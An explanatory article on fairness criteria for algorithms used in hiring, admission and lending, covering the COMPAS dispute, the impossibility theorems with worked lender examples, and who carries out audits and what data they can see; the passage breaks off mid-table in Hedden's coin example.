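# Fairness audits of hiring, admission and lending algorithms: conflicting criteria and case evidence

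## How scores, cut-offs and group fairness criteria work

Employers, universities and lenders often have far more applicants than their staff can consider closely, and many use software to sort them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US employers that screen or rank applicants with algorithms at over 90%. The software turns information about each applicant, such as test answers, grades or a credit record, into a score. Applicants who score above a cut-off go forward to an interview, a place or a loan. A fairness audit measures how much the results differ between groups of applicants, usually grouped by race, sex or age.

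There are several reasonable ways to measure the gap between groups, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system. Much of the vocabulary became familiar through a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at the same rate in both groups. As *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed, both findings hold up in the data, because the two sides had measured different things.

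### From a score to a decision

An applicant's score is a number that predicts whether he or she would meet a goal, such as repaying a loan. Applicants who score above a set value, the cut-off, are selected, which means recommended, admitted or approved depending on the setting. An applicant is qualified if he or she would in fact meet that goal. Who counts as qualified therefore depends on what the builders chose to predict, which differs a good deal between hiring, admission and lending.

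Lending has the clearest outcome to predict. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, explains credit scoring in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examiners' manual whose text dates from March 2007. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months. A bank building its own model normally starts with at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. It has to guess how loans to the rejected applicants would have gone.

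Each bank sets its own cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. Some banks also have an employee review applications that score within a set band, and staff can override the cut-off in either direction. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off.

In hiring, the outcome to predict is less clear. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined the websites of 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments and found that vendors generally let the client choose the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales figures or how long people stay. Performance reviews can carry the reviewer's prejudice into the model, and they exist only for people the firm hired.

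Scores from the vendor pymetrics are less directly tied to job performance. Applicants play online games, and for each role pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database. The score therefore measures resemblance to people the employer already has, so it at least partly predicts past hiring choices. Scores run from 0 to 1 and the standard cut-off is 0.5, though some clients prefer finer tiers. Employers then decide whom to interview, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so it is doubtful how much human judgement remains at that stage. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. The models gave that result to 41.8% of applications on average.

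In university admission, the link between a score and a decision can be loose or tight. Denmark's central system ranks applicants by their school grade average, and a second quota ranks those who opt in by human assessment. Places go to the highest-ranked applicants in each quota, so the cut-off falls where the places run out and is not set in advance. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024) trained models on applicants' earlier grades to predict who would complete the degree, then compared the models' hypothetical rankings with the real ones.

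AI has a much more limited role at Virginia Tech, where one human and one AI model now score each application essay on a 12-point scale (*FAQs*, 2025). If the two scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay, and admissions staff make every final decision. The university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric (Fortune, 2025), so its score is roughly a prediction of the mark a human reader would give. An audit could check whether the model agrees with human readers equally well for every group, but that would not show whether the human readers were fair. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions offices across the United States turning to AI to read essays and review transcripts.

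### The four possible outcomes

Once there is a cut-off and a meaning for "qualified", every applicant falls into one of four cells.

| | Selected | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified | true positive | false negative |
| Unqualified | false positive | true negative |

In hiring, admission and lending, a "positive" is an applicant who is selected, so a false positive is someone who gets the job, place or loan and then does badly. A false negative is an applicant who was good enough but was rejected, and so has a grievance. In criminal justice research, by contrast, a positive is a person labelled high-risk, so a false positive is someone whom the court may treat too harshly. Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, also distinguish handing out goods from handing out punishments.

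Nearly all the group criteria compare ratios of these cells across groups. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 would repay, and in group B, 400 would, so the groups' base rates are 60% and 40%. In both groups, the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | A approved | A rejected | B approved | B rejected |
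| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay | 480 | 120 | 320 | 80 |
| Would not repay | 80 | 320 | 120 | 480 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 440 | 560 |

Only an invented example can have the complete table, because a real lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

### Selection rates and error rates

In the formulas below, P(selected | A) is the share of group A that the lender selects, and P(selected | qualified, A) is the share of group A's qualified members that the lender selects.

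*Demographic parity* holds when the selection rates are equal:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

Demographic parity addresses the simplest complaint, that a group gets fewer of the loans, places or jobs. In the example, the approval rates are 56% and 44%, so demographic parity fails. The criterion needs no information about who was qualified, which makes it easy to compute but also open to criticism. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match, and that it rules out perfect prediction wherever base rates differ. In the example, a lender who could foresee every repayment would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

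The *impact ratio* turns the same comparison into a single number:

impact ratio for B = P(selected | B) / P(selected | most selected group)

The ratio of the two groups' approval rates addresses the same complaint, but it measures the size of the gap, so small gaps need not cause concern. Here the ratio is 44/56, or 0.79. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. This lender falls just short, and eight more approvals in group B would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8. The clairvoyant lender's ratio would be lower, at 0.67.

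Because small samples produce low ratios by luck, Bommasani and colleagues, following US guidance, count a gap only if it also passes a test of statistical significance. The test divides the gap in selection rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (0.56 − 0.44) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 5.4

The two 0.5s come from the overall selection rate (1,000 approvals among 2,000 applicants), and the threshold for statistical significance is 1.96. With 50 applicants in each group and the same percentages, the impact ratio would still be 0.79, but z would be only 1.2, so the gap would not be significant.

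*Equalized odds* brings in who was qualified. It holds when both of these are true:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

Equalized odds requires both false negative rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Chouldechova calls this error rate balance. It addresses the complaint that a system's mistakes harm one group more often than another, which was ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. The example lender satisfies it exactly, because it approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not in both groups. Perfect prediction also satisfies it, which is a large part of its appeal for Hardt and colleagues. They also argue that if a lender predicts badly for one group, this criterion shifts the burden of the poor prediction from the applicants to the lender, who can reduce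 it by collecting better data.

*Equal opportunity* keeps only the condition on the qualified:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

Equal opportunity is narrower than equalized odds because it requires only that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. A lender that approved 20% of the applicants who would not repay in group A and 40% of those in group B could still satisfy equal opportunity, but would violate equalized odds.

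Both criteria compare rates, not head counts. Equal opportunity holds for the example lender even though it wrongly turns away 120 people in group A and 80 in group B.

### What a selection means, and what a score means

The criteria so far start from the applicants and look at what happened to them. One can also start from the result and look at who received it. *Predictive parity* holds when the selected are equally likely to be qualified in every group:

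P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

In group A, 480 of the 560 approved applicants repay (85.7%). In group B, 320 of 440 do (72.7%). The lender's error rates are identical in the two groups, but predictive parity fails by 13 percentage points because the base rates differ. Group B contains more people who would not repay, so with the same 20% error rate the lender approves 120 of them, compared with 80 in group A. Showing how general and how large this conflict is requires a proof.

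Predictive parity addresses the complaint that a selection carries different information for different groups. An investor buying the loans, or anyone else who relies on the lender's approvals, has reason to trust an approval from group B less. Morgenstern and Roth extend the idea to rejections, where the example also fails, because 27.3% of those rejected in group A would have repaid, against 14.3% in group B. They think this kind of equality suits a tool that informs a human decision, because the reader needs a result to mean the same thing for everybody, and that equal error rates suit a tool that makes the decision itself. The distinction is helpful, but it is not obvious whether a "do not recommend" among 2,404 applications informs the decision or makes it.

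*Calibration within groups* concerns the scores before anyone applies a cut-off:

P(qualified | score = s, A) = P(qualified | score = s, B), for every value of s

Chouldechova's version requires only that, at each score s, the same share of people in every group be qualified. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires that share to equal s, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. In a case from the FDIC's manual, a bank's chart predicts that 1 in 20 borrowers with a given score will go bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. If the rate is 5 in 20 in every group, the score is wrong and fails the stricter test, but it passes Chouldechova's at that value.

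Calibration addresses the complaint that the same score can mean different things for different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 0.7 meant a higher chance of repayment in group A than in group B, a loan officer who knew this would have a clear incentive to consider the applicant's group as well as the score.

People confuse calibration, which is a property of the whole score, with predictive parity, which is a property of one cut-off. Suppose a calibrated score takes only two values above the cut-off of 0.5. In both groups, 90% of people who score 0.9 repay, and 60% of people who score 0.6 do. Each group has 400 approved applicants. In group A, 300 of them score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6, so 82.5% repay. In group B, 100 score 0.9 and 300 score 0.6, so 67.5% repay. Predictive parity fails even though the score is calibrated, because a larger share of group A's approved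 applicants have the higher score.

Predictive parity can also hold when a score is badly calibrated for one group. Suppose each group has 200 people with a score of 0.9 and 200 with a score of 0.6. In group A, 90% of the higher scorers and 60% of the lower scorers repay, while in group B, 75% repay at both scores. At a cut-off of 0.5, everyone is approved and 75% of each group repays, so predictive parity holds even though the score is badly calibrated for group B. If the lender raises the cut-off to 0.8, the repayment rates among those approved become 90% and 75%, and predictive parity fails. An auditor who tests one cut-off therefore learns little about another, which matters because lenders move their cut-offs as the economy changes.

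Equalized odds can also be applied to the whole score. If qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do unqualified people, then equalized odds holds at every cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that the average score of qualified people be the same in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people.

Some authors prefer the terms independence for demographic parity, separation for equalized odds, and sufficiency for a looser form of calibration. In the Danish admission models, Nielsen and colleagues found no evidence against sufficiency for sex, native origin or socioeconomic status, but they rejected separation and independence in nearly every case. A given score meant about the same thing for each group, while the error rates and average scores differed.

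### Who carries out an audit, and what they can see

Who the auditor is affects what data they can use, and therefore which of these criteria they can compute. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) treat an algorithm audit as an evaluation of an algorithmic system "for accountability purposes". They distinguish first-party audits by the organisation's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by outsiders.

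Vendors can see more of their own systems than outsiders can, including the inputs, the model and the scores. Several of the hiring vendors in Raghavan and colleagues' 2019 review test each model against the four-fifths rule before release. When a model fails, HireVue and pymetrics remove or give less weight to the inputs most closely correlated with the protected trait, then test again. The review found that every vendor that made a concrete claim about bias was referring to equal selection rates. Few of the vendors published anything about whether their scores predicted job performance, so readers of their websites could not have checked error rates.

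Hired auditors see the data that the client gives them. New York City created a market for these auditors with Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit that includes the data sources and impact ratios (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), the audit firm Eticas says it built a "lite" version of its auditing software to the law's specifications and sells it for a fraction of the price of a manual audit. The firm's full product also tracks error rates and changes over time, but a client who wants only to comply has little reason to pay for those features.

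Regulators can have legal powers to demand records, but they do not always examine the model itself. FDIC examiners review a bank's validation work and override reports, and can compare delinquency rates at each score level. They leave model validation to the bank, and their main concern is whether the score ranks risk correctly. Even the bank may not see the whole model, because vendors sometimes refuse to share key formulas. In the Netherlands, the Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits in 2021 using only four-cell tables for each group. These tables were enough to serve as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

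Outside researchers usually have the least access, with some exceptions. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications under an agreement that does not let the company edit, restrict or veto the research. The records contain game results, scores and recommendations, but only 40.2% of applicants had reported their race. They include no data on how people performed once hired, so researchers can use them to calculate impact ratios but not error rates. Outsiders without such access have to reconstruct the system. The French group La Quadrature du Net, for example, built a replica of the family allowance fund's fraud model from what it knew of the design and ran invented households through it.

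More detailed data do not always make an audit more reliable. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one of which predicts reoffending among about 25,800 people on parole in Georgia, using data degraded in the ways that organisations degrade them before sharing. Four-cell tables stayed reliable even with random noise added to protect privacy, provided the sample was not small. Individual records were less reliable. When the true gap between Black and white people in the rate of high-risk labels was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a bias against the wrong group. Leaving out a single important input could also mislead an auditor who had to rerun the model.

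The human steps are the hardest part for anyone to observe. Staff choose search terms and open some files but not others, and often nobody records these choices. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends that agencies log them and that contracts with vendors guarantee access to documentation and operational data. A buyer has more leverage before signing a contract than an auditor has afterwards.

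## Which fairness criteria cannot hold together, and by how much

The lender in the A and B example satisfies equalized odds but not predictive parity, because the base rates differ. It cannot equalize repayment rates among approved applicants in the two groups without violating equalized odds, unless it makes no bad loans.

### How the COMPAS dispute led to the theorems

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who studied educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once, as Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

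The COMPAS dispute of 2016 revived interest in the subject. ProPublica had also found that Black defendants who reoffended were about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk label, so both error rates differed. Northpointe showed predictive parity in the same records, which raised the question of whether any tool could have satisfied both sides. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan answered this question for scores, and Chouldechova answered it at about the same time for decisions at a cut-off.

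Chouldechova used the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had counted COMPAS scores above 4, on a scale of 1 to 10, as high-risk, and some critics thought 7 was a better cut-off. Chouldechova found that predictive parity held, at least roughly, at every cut-off from 4 upwards, and that the error rates differed at all of them. The choice of cut-off therefore could not explain the disagreement, but the base rates could, since 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in these records reoffended within two years.

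### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of selected applicants who are qualified, which is what predictive parity compares. The group's selected applicants then consist of

true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

false positives = N × (1 − p) × FPR

By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting that equal to the ratio of the two lines above, and solving for FPR, gives

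FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In group A this is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.20, and in group B it is 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.20. The identity follows from the four-cell table alone, so it holds for every decision rule, including a loan officer's intuitive judgment.

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the only term that still differs is p/(1 − p), the odds that an applicant is qualified. Those odds are 1.5 in group A and 0.667 in group B, so group A's false positive rate must be 2.25 times group B's. The two rates can be equal only if PPV is 100%, which makes both zero. A very cautious lender could in principle reach a PPV of 100% while still turning away some good borrowers.

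The same arithmetic accounts for most of the gap that ProPublica found in false positive rates. Base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants give odds of 1.04 and 0.64, so with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the Black false positive rate would be 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was nearly 2 because Black defendants had a lower false negative rate, which makes the last term of the identity larger.

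### Reworking the lender's decisions

The identity also gives the price of fixing the lender's predictive parity problem. Suppose the lender wants group B's approvals to be as reliable as group A's, with a PPV of 85.7%, and wants to go on approving 80% of the applicants in group B who would repay ("good borrowers" from here on). Then

FPR for B = 0.667 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.089

The lender can now approve only 53 of group B's 600 bad borrowers (about 9%), down from 120 (20%). It still approves 20% of group A's bad borrowers, so equalized odds fails. The impact ratio also drops from 0.79 to 0.67.

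| | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers approved | Approved applicants who repay | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, in every case | 80% | 20% | 85.7% | |
| B, original decisions | 80% | 20% | 72.7% | 0.79 |
| B, with A's PPV | 80% | 8.9% | 85.7% | 0.67 |
| B, with A's selection rate | 80% | 40% | 57.1% | 1.00 |
| B, with A's selection rate and every good borrower approved | 100% | 26.7% | 71.4% | 1.00 |

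A group's selection rate equals p × (1 − FNR)/PPV, so when two groups have the same FNR and the same PPV, their impact ratio equals the ratio of their base rates, here 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The accuracy of the predictions does not affect this ratio. Loosening the standard for group A instead would not change it either. If the lender brought group A's PPV down to 72.7% by approving 45% of its bad borrowers, it would approve 660 applicants from A and 440 from B, and the ratio would still be 0.67. A lender that satisfies both predictive parity and equal opportunity can pass the four-fifths rule only if the lower base rate is at least four-fifths of the higher one.

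The second row for group B also assumes that the lender can reject 67 more bad borrowers without rejecting any good ones. Raising the cut-off for B would turn away good borrowers along with bad ones, so the lender would need better information about group B, which it may not have.

### Demographic parity and the other criteria

In the last two rows of the table, the lender approves 56% of each group. Group B has only 400 borrowers who will repay, so even a lender that found all of them would also have to approve 160 who will not. Group B's PPV therefore cannot exceed 400/560, or 71.4%, well below group A's 85.7%.

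The conflict with equalized odds is easiest to see from the selection rate, which is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

gap in selection rates = (difference in base rates) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

For the example lender, this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the gap between 56% and 44%. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) conclude in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that the gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, as it would by lottery. When base rates differ, the gap in selection rates widens as the lender gets better at telling good borrowers from bad.

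Demographic parity is compatible with equal opportunity, which compares only qualified applicants. Bargh and colleagues give a hypothetical bank that screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. The bank passes 30% of each group and 70% of those in each group who would repay on time, so both criteria hold. But it also passes 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay on time and 26% of the young workers who would not. As a result, 78% of the experienced workers who pass would repay on time but only 23% of the young ones, a gap that an auditor would miss by checking only selection rates and equal opportunity.

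Predictive parity at a single cut-off can also hold alongside demographic parity if the lender approves few enough people. Suppose it approves 350 applicants from each of groups A and B, and 300 of each 350 repay. Selection rates and PPVs are then equal, but only half of group A's good borrowers get a loan, compared with three-quarters of group B's.

Calibration is more demanding because it applies to the whole range of scores. In its strict form, each score equals the share of its holders who are qualified, so a group's average score must equal its base rate. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, calibration therefore rules out demographic parity, in the sense of equal average scores, when base rates differ. Selection rates can still be equal at a particular cut-off. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and half 0.3, while half of group B scores 0.7 and half 0.1. The scores can be calibrated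 for both groups, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 then selects half of each group, but a cut-off of 0.8 selects half of group A and nobody from group B.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are strict calibration within groups, balance for qualified people, and balance for unqualified people, where balance means equal average scores across groups.

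The idea of the proof fits in a few lines. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that each group's average score equals its base rate, so that

(1 − p)x + py = p

With the base rates of the example, this gives one equation for each group:

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 (group A)

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4 (group B)

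The two lines cross only at x = 0, y = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every unqualified person must then score 0 and every qualified person 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would coincide and the conflict would disappear.

The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a committee would not help. Allowing small violations of the three conditions does not help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as these violations shrink towards zero, the case must approach perfect prediction or equal base rates.

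Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but do not guarantee it. Giving everybody the base rate as their score always works in that case, but such a score is no use to a lender. Passing a fixed list of tests also does not settle whether two groups get the same treatment. Smola and Smola prove that, for any finite checklist of criteria of the usual kind, some further criterion fails if the groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates. For example, two groups can have the same average score while the scores in one are much more spread out.

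Transforming the inputs until they carry no trace of group membership does not avoid the conflict either. If the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, so does any score computed from them, and the average scores are then equal. But calibration requires the averages to differ when base rates differ. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) derives this conflict from the known theorems. Smola and Smola also prove that the inputs lose all predictive value if they must also have the same distribution in both groups among qualified people, and among unqualified people.

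### Keeping calibration and one error condition

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a score can meet two of the three conditions by being calibrated and satisfying one error condition, such as equal average scores for qualified people. It cannot satisfy a second error condition as well unless it is perfect. The paper also derived the best way to meet two conditions, which is unattractive. The developer takes the group with the more accurate scores and replaces the scores of a random share of its members with the group's base rate. The group's scores stay calibrated but become less informative, until the two groups match on that error condition.

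The A and B example shows how severe this can be. Suppose each applicant's score is the repayment rate of the people in the same group who got the same decision: 0.857 or 0.273 in group A, and 0.727 or 0.143 in group B. These scores are calibrated within groups, but good borrowers average 0.74 in group A and 0.61 in group B. To lower group A's average for good borrowers to 0.61, the lender would have to replace the scores of 93% of group A with 0.6, the group's overall repayment rate. This would widen the gap between the two groups' bad borrowers from 0.13 to 0.32.

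Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. On income data, they could equalize the average shortfall in the scores of high-earning men and women, but the gap in the other kind of error widened. On heart disease data, they equalized a weighted sum of the two kinds of error between middle-aged and older patients, which did little harm because the groups were already close. On the COMPAS data, the method could not work, because even giving every white defendant the same score would not have made their predictions as bad as those for Black defendants. Pleiss and colleagues object to the method because it equalizes by making one group worse off and leaves individual outcomes to chance. They would prefer to collect better data on the group with the worse predictions.

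### An accounting identity for the size of the conflict

The theorems show that the fairness criteria cannot all hold, but not by how much they must be violated. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an exact amount. It assumes only that the score is globally calibrated, which means, for example, that 70% of all people who score 0.7 are qualified when the groups are pooled. The score may still be miscalibrated within each group.

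They measure two kinds of violation. *Miscalibration* is the gap between the groups in the share of people who are qualified at a given score, added up over all scores. *Imbalance* is the gap between the groups' average scores, taken separately among qualified and unqualified people and then added up. In both sums, a gap has more weight where there are many people and where both groups are well represented. The identity is

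miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × D

The mean squared error is the average of (outcome − score)², where the outcome is 1 for a qualified person and 0 otherwise. D is the share of qualified people who belong to group A minus the share of unqualified people who do. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget", but the violations must add up to this amount, not just stay within it.

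The derivation splits one covariance in two different ways. Let Y be the outcome, Z the score, and G a variable that is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. The covariance of Y and G measures how strongly being qualified goes with being in group A. Part of that association appears among people with the same score, and this part is the miscalibration. Because the score is globally calibrated, the rest equals the association between score and group:

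Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(Z, G)

The association between score and group splits in the same way. Part of it appears among people with the same outcome, and this part is the imbalance. The rest arises because qualified people score higher and the groups contain different shares of them. With a yes-or-no outcome, that remainder works out at D × Var(Z), where Var stands for the variance:

Cov(Z, G) = imbalance + D × Var(Z)

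With a yes-or-no outcome, Cov(Y, G) is also equal to D × Var(Y). Putting the pieces together gives

miscalibration + imbalance = D × [Var(Y) − Var(Z)]

For a globally calibrated score, the difference between the two variances is exactly the mean squared error, which completes the argument.

We can calculate every term for the example lender from the four-cell tables. Of the 1,000 applicants it approves, 800 repay, and of the 1,000 it rejects, 200 would have repaid. Its decisions are therefore equivalent to a globally calibrated score of 0.8 for approval and 0.2 for rejection, with a mean squared error of 0.16. Group A has 60% of the good borrowers and 40% of the bad ones, so D is 0.2 and the budget is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. The error rates are equal, so imbalance is zero and miscalibration accounts for the whole budget. Half of it comes from the gap in repayment among approved applicants and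 half from the gap among rejected ones.

If the lender gives group B the same PPV as group A, as in the reworked table, the mean squared error falls to 0.138 and the budget to 0.028. About a third of this budget is now imbalance caused by the unequal false positive rates. The rest is miscalibration among rejected applicants, because 27% of those in group A would have repaid, compared with 13% in group B. A much better model, with an assumed mean squared error of 0.08, would halve the original budget to 0.016.

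When base rates are fixed and outcomes are yes-or-no, a more accurate score reduces the total unfairness, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only redistribute it. But the budget is a net figure. A gap that favours group A can cancel one that favours group B, so the total can be small even when there are large violations in opposite directions. The budget also depends on each group's share of applicants. If group B made up only 1% of applicants, D would fall from 0.2 to about 0.008, and the budget would be tiny even if the gaps group B's members faced were as wide as before.

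Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard datasets: COMPAS, US incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. They first trained four types of model on increasing numbers of inputs. The sum of the violations closely followed the predicted line and shrank as accuracy rose. This was expected because the identity is algebraic, but it suggests that the samples were large enough.

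In their second, more informative experiment, they ran widely used bias-reduction methods from two software toolkits and a model of their own with an adjustable penalty on imbalance. Methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another and reduce accuracy, so the total grew. When they penalized imbalance only among people with a positive outcome, imbalance among everyone else also improved on some datasets. On COMPAS, that imbalance reached zero and then reversed direction.

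### Approximate equality

Few auditors insist on exact equality, and much of the conflict disappears if they allow a margin. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that are nearly the same in two groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found many such combinations when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. These combinations were easier to find when base rates were near 50% and PPV was high. Elzayn and Goldin's identity helps explain why accuracy matters, since greater accuracy reduces the total disparity, making it easier to keep the gap in each measure within the tolerance.

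The example lender, whose two groups have base rates 20 points apart, is close to keeping every gap within five points. It would do so if it approved 80% of good borrowers in both groups, 15% of bad borrowers in group A and 10% in group B, which would give PPVs of 88.9% and 84.2%. This would require better predictions than it makes now. Its impact ratio would be only 0.70, because this set of criteria does not include demographic parity.

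Bell and colleagues then examined 32 pairings of an outcome and a trait such as sex or race in real data. In 29 of them, all three criteria could hold approximately for at least one choice of how many people to select. Any choice would work for defaults on Taiwanese loans, where the rates were 21% for women and 24% for men. No choice would work for results in a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils.

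These results establish less than the count suggests, because the optimizer had access to everyone's actual outcome and could select people accordingly. They show that a suitable set of people exists, but a real model has to predict outcomes and may not find that set.

A fixed tolerance in percentage points is also very lenient when few people are selected. Bell and colleagues suggest that fair models can be easier to find in this same situation. Suppose the lender approves 50 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, and 90% of each repay. It then approves 7.5% of group A's good borrowers and 4.5% of group B's, and hardly any bad borrowers from either group. All three criteria hold within five points, yet the impact ratio is 0.40.

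### Different criteria at different stages

The theorem for scores applies when the same scores must be both calibrated and balanced. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the score to be calibrated, but require equal error rates only for the decisions made at the cut-off. Both can then hold even if base rates differ, provided that in each group the share of qualified people is at least as high as the cut-off among those selected and below it among those rejected.

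The example lender meets this condition at any cut-off between 0.273 and 0.727. The four-value score from the discussion of Pleiss and colleagues is calibrated within groups, and every cut-off in that range reproduces the original decisions, with their equal error rates. A lender that wanted a 90% chance of repayment could not use this score, because approved applicants do not repay that often in any group. The score must also depend on the applicant's group, and Reich and Vijaykumar's proposed method for building such scores involves some randomization.

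On the COMPAS data, they produced calibrated scores with equal error rates at the "high risk" cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues could not reconcile calibration with equal error rates on the same data, but the two results are consistent because Pleiss and colleagues compared average scores rather than decisions. Chouldechova's result also still holds. When error rates are equal and base rates differ, PPVs differ, so a high-risk label still means different things in the two groups.

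They also simulated a lender, using a US household survey to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility bills. This time they equalized only the approval rate for good borrowers, a criterion called equal opportunity. The most accurate score approved 79.5% of good borrowers with higher education and 66.1% of those without it. The adjusted score approved 72.7% of good borrowers in both groups and raised the lender's losses by about 3%. A score that left out sensitive inputs, such as demographic details, approved only 60.3% and 51.8% and raised losses by 14%.

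### Outcomes that are not yes or no

All these theorems treat people as either qualified or unqualified, but many outcomes are a matter of degree, such as sales figures or the share of a loan that a borrower pays back. Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can then disappear. In their example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether a person's outcome is in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. Members of one group make up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The groups' average outcomes differ (0.7 and 0.3), and the predictions are imperfect. Yet the predictions are calibrated for both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction.

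Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if one group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and predictions never vary more sharply than outcomes do. Their example avoids the impossibility because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint.

The conflict can also return if somebody converts the outcome to yes or no. Suppose only people with outcomes above 0.8 count as qualified. The base rates are then 36% and 4%, and a calibrated score gives 0.4 to everyone in the upper half and 0 to everyone else. Qualified people score 0.4 in both groups, but unqualified people average 0.34 in one group and 0.03 in the other.

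## How an auditor chooses a criterion, and what the data allow

An imperfect score cannot meet every fairness criterion when base rates differ between groups, so an auditor has to decide which failures matter most. Sometimes the law determines the choice. When it doesn't, the choice depends on what applicants can fairly demand and whether anyone has the records needed to calculate the criterion.

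### Calibration and the coin-flip argument

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that of eleven criteria in the literature, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. In his thought experiment, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No algorithm could predict better, and nobody fares worse because of the room they are in.

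Hedden then picks a particular set of coins for each room, and assumes that they land heads exactly as often as the labels predict.

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
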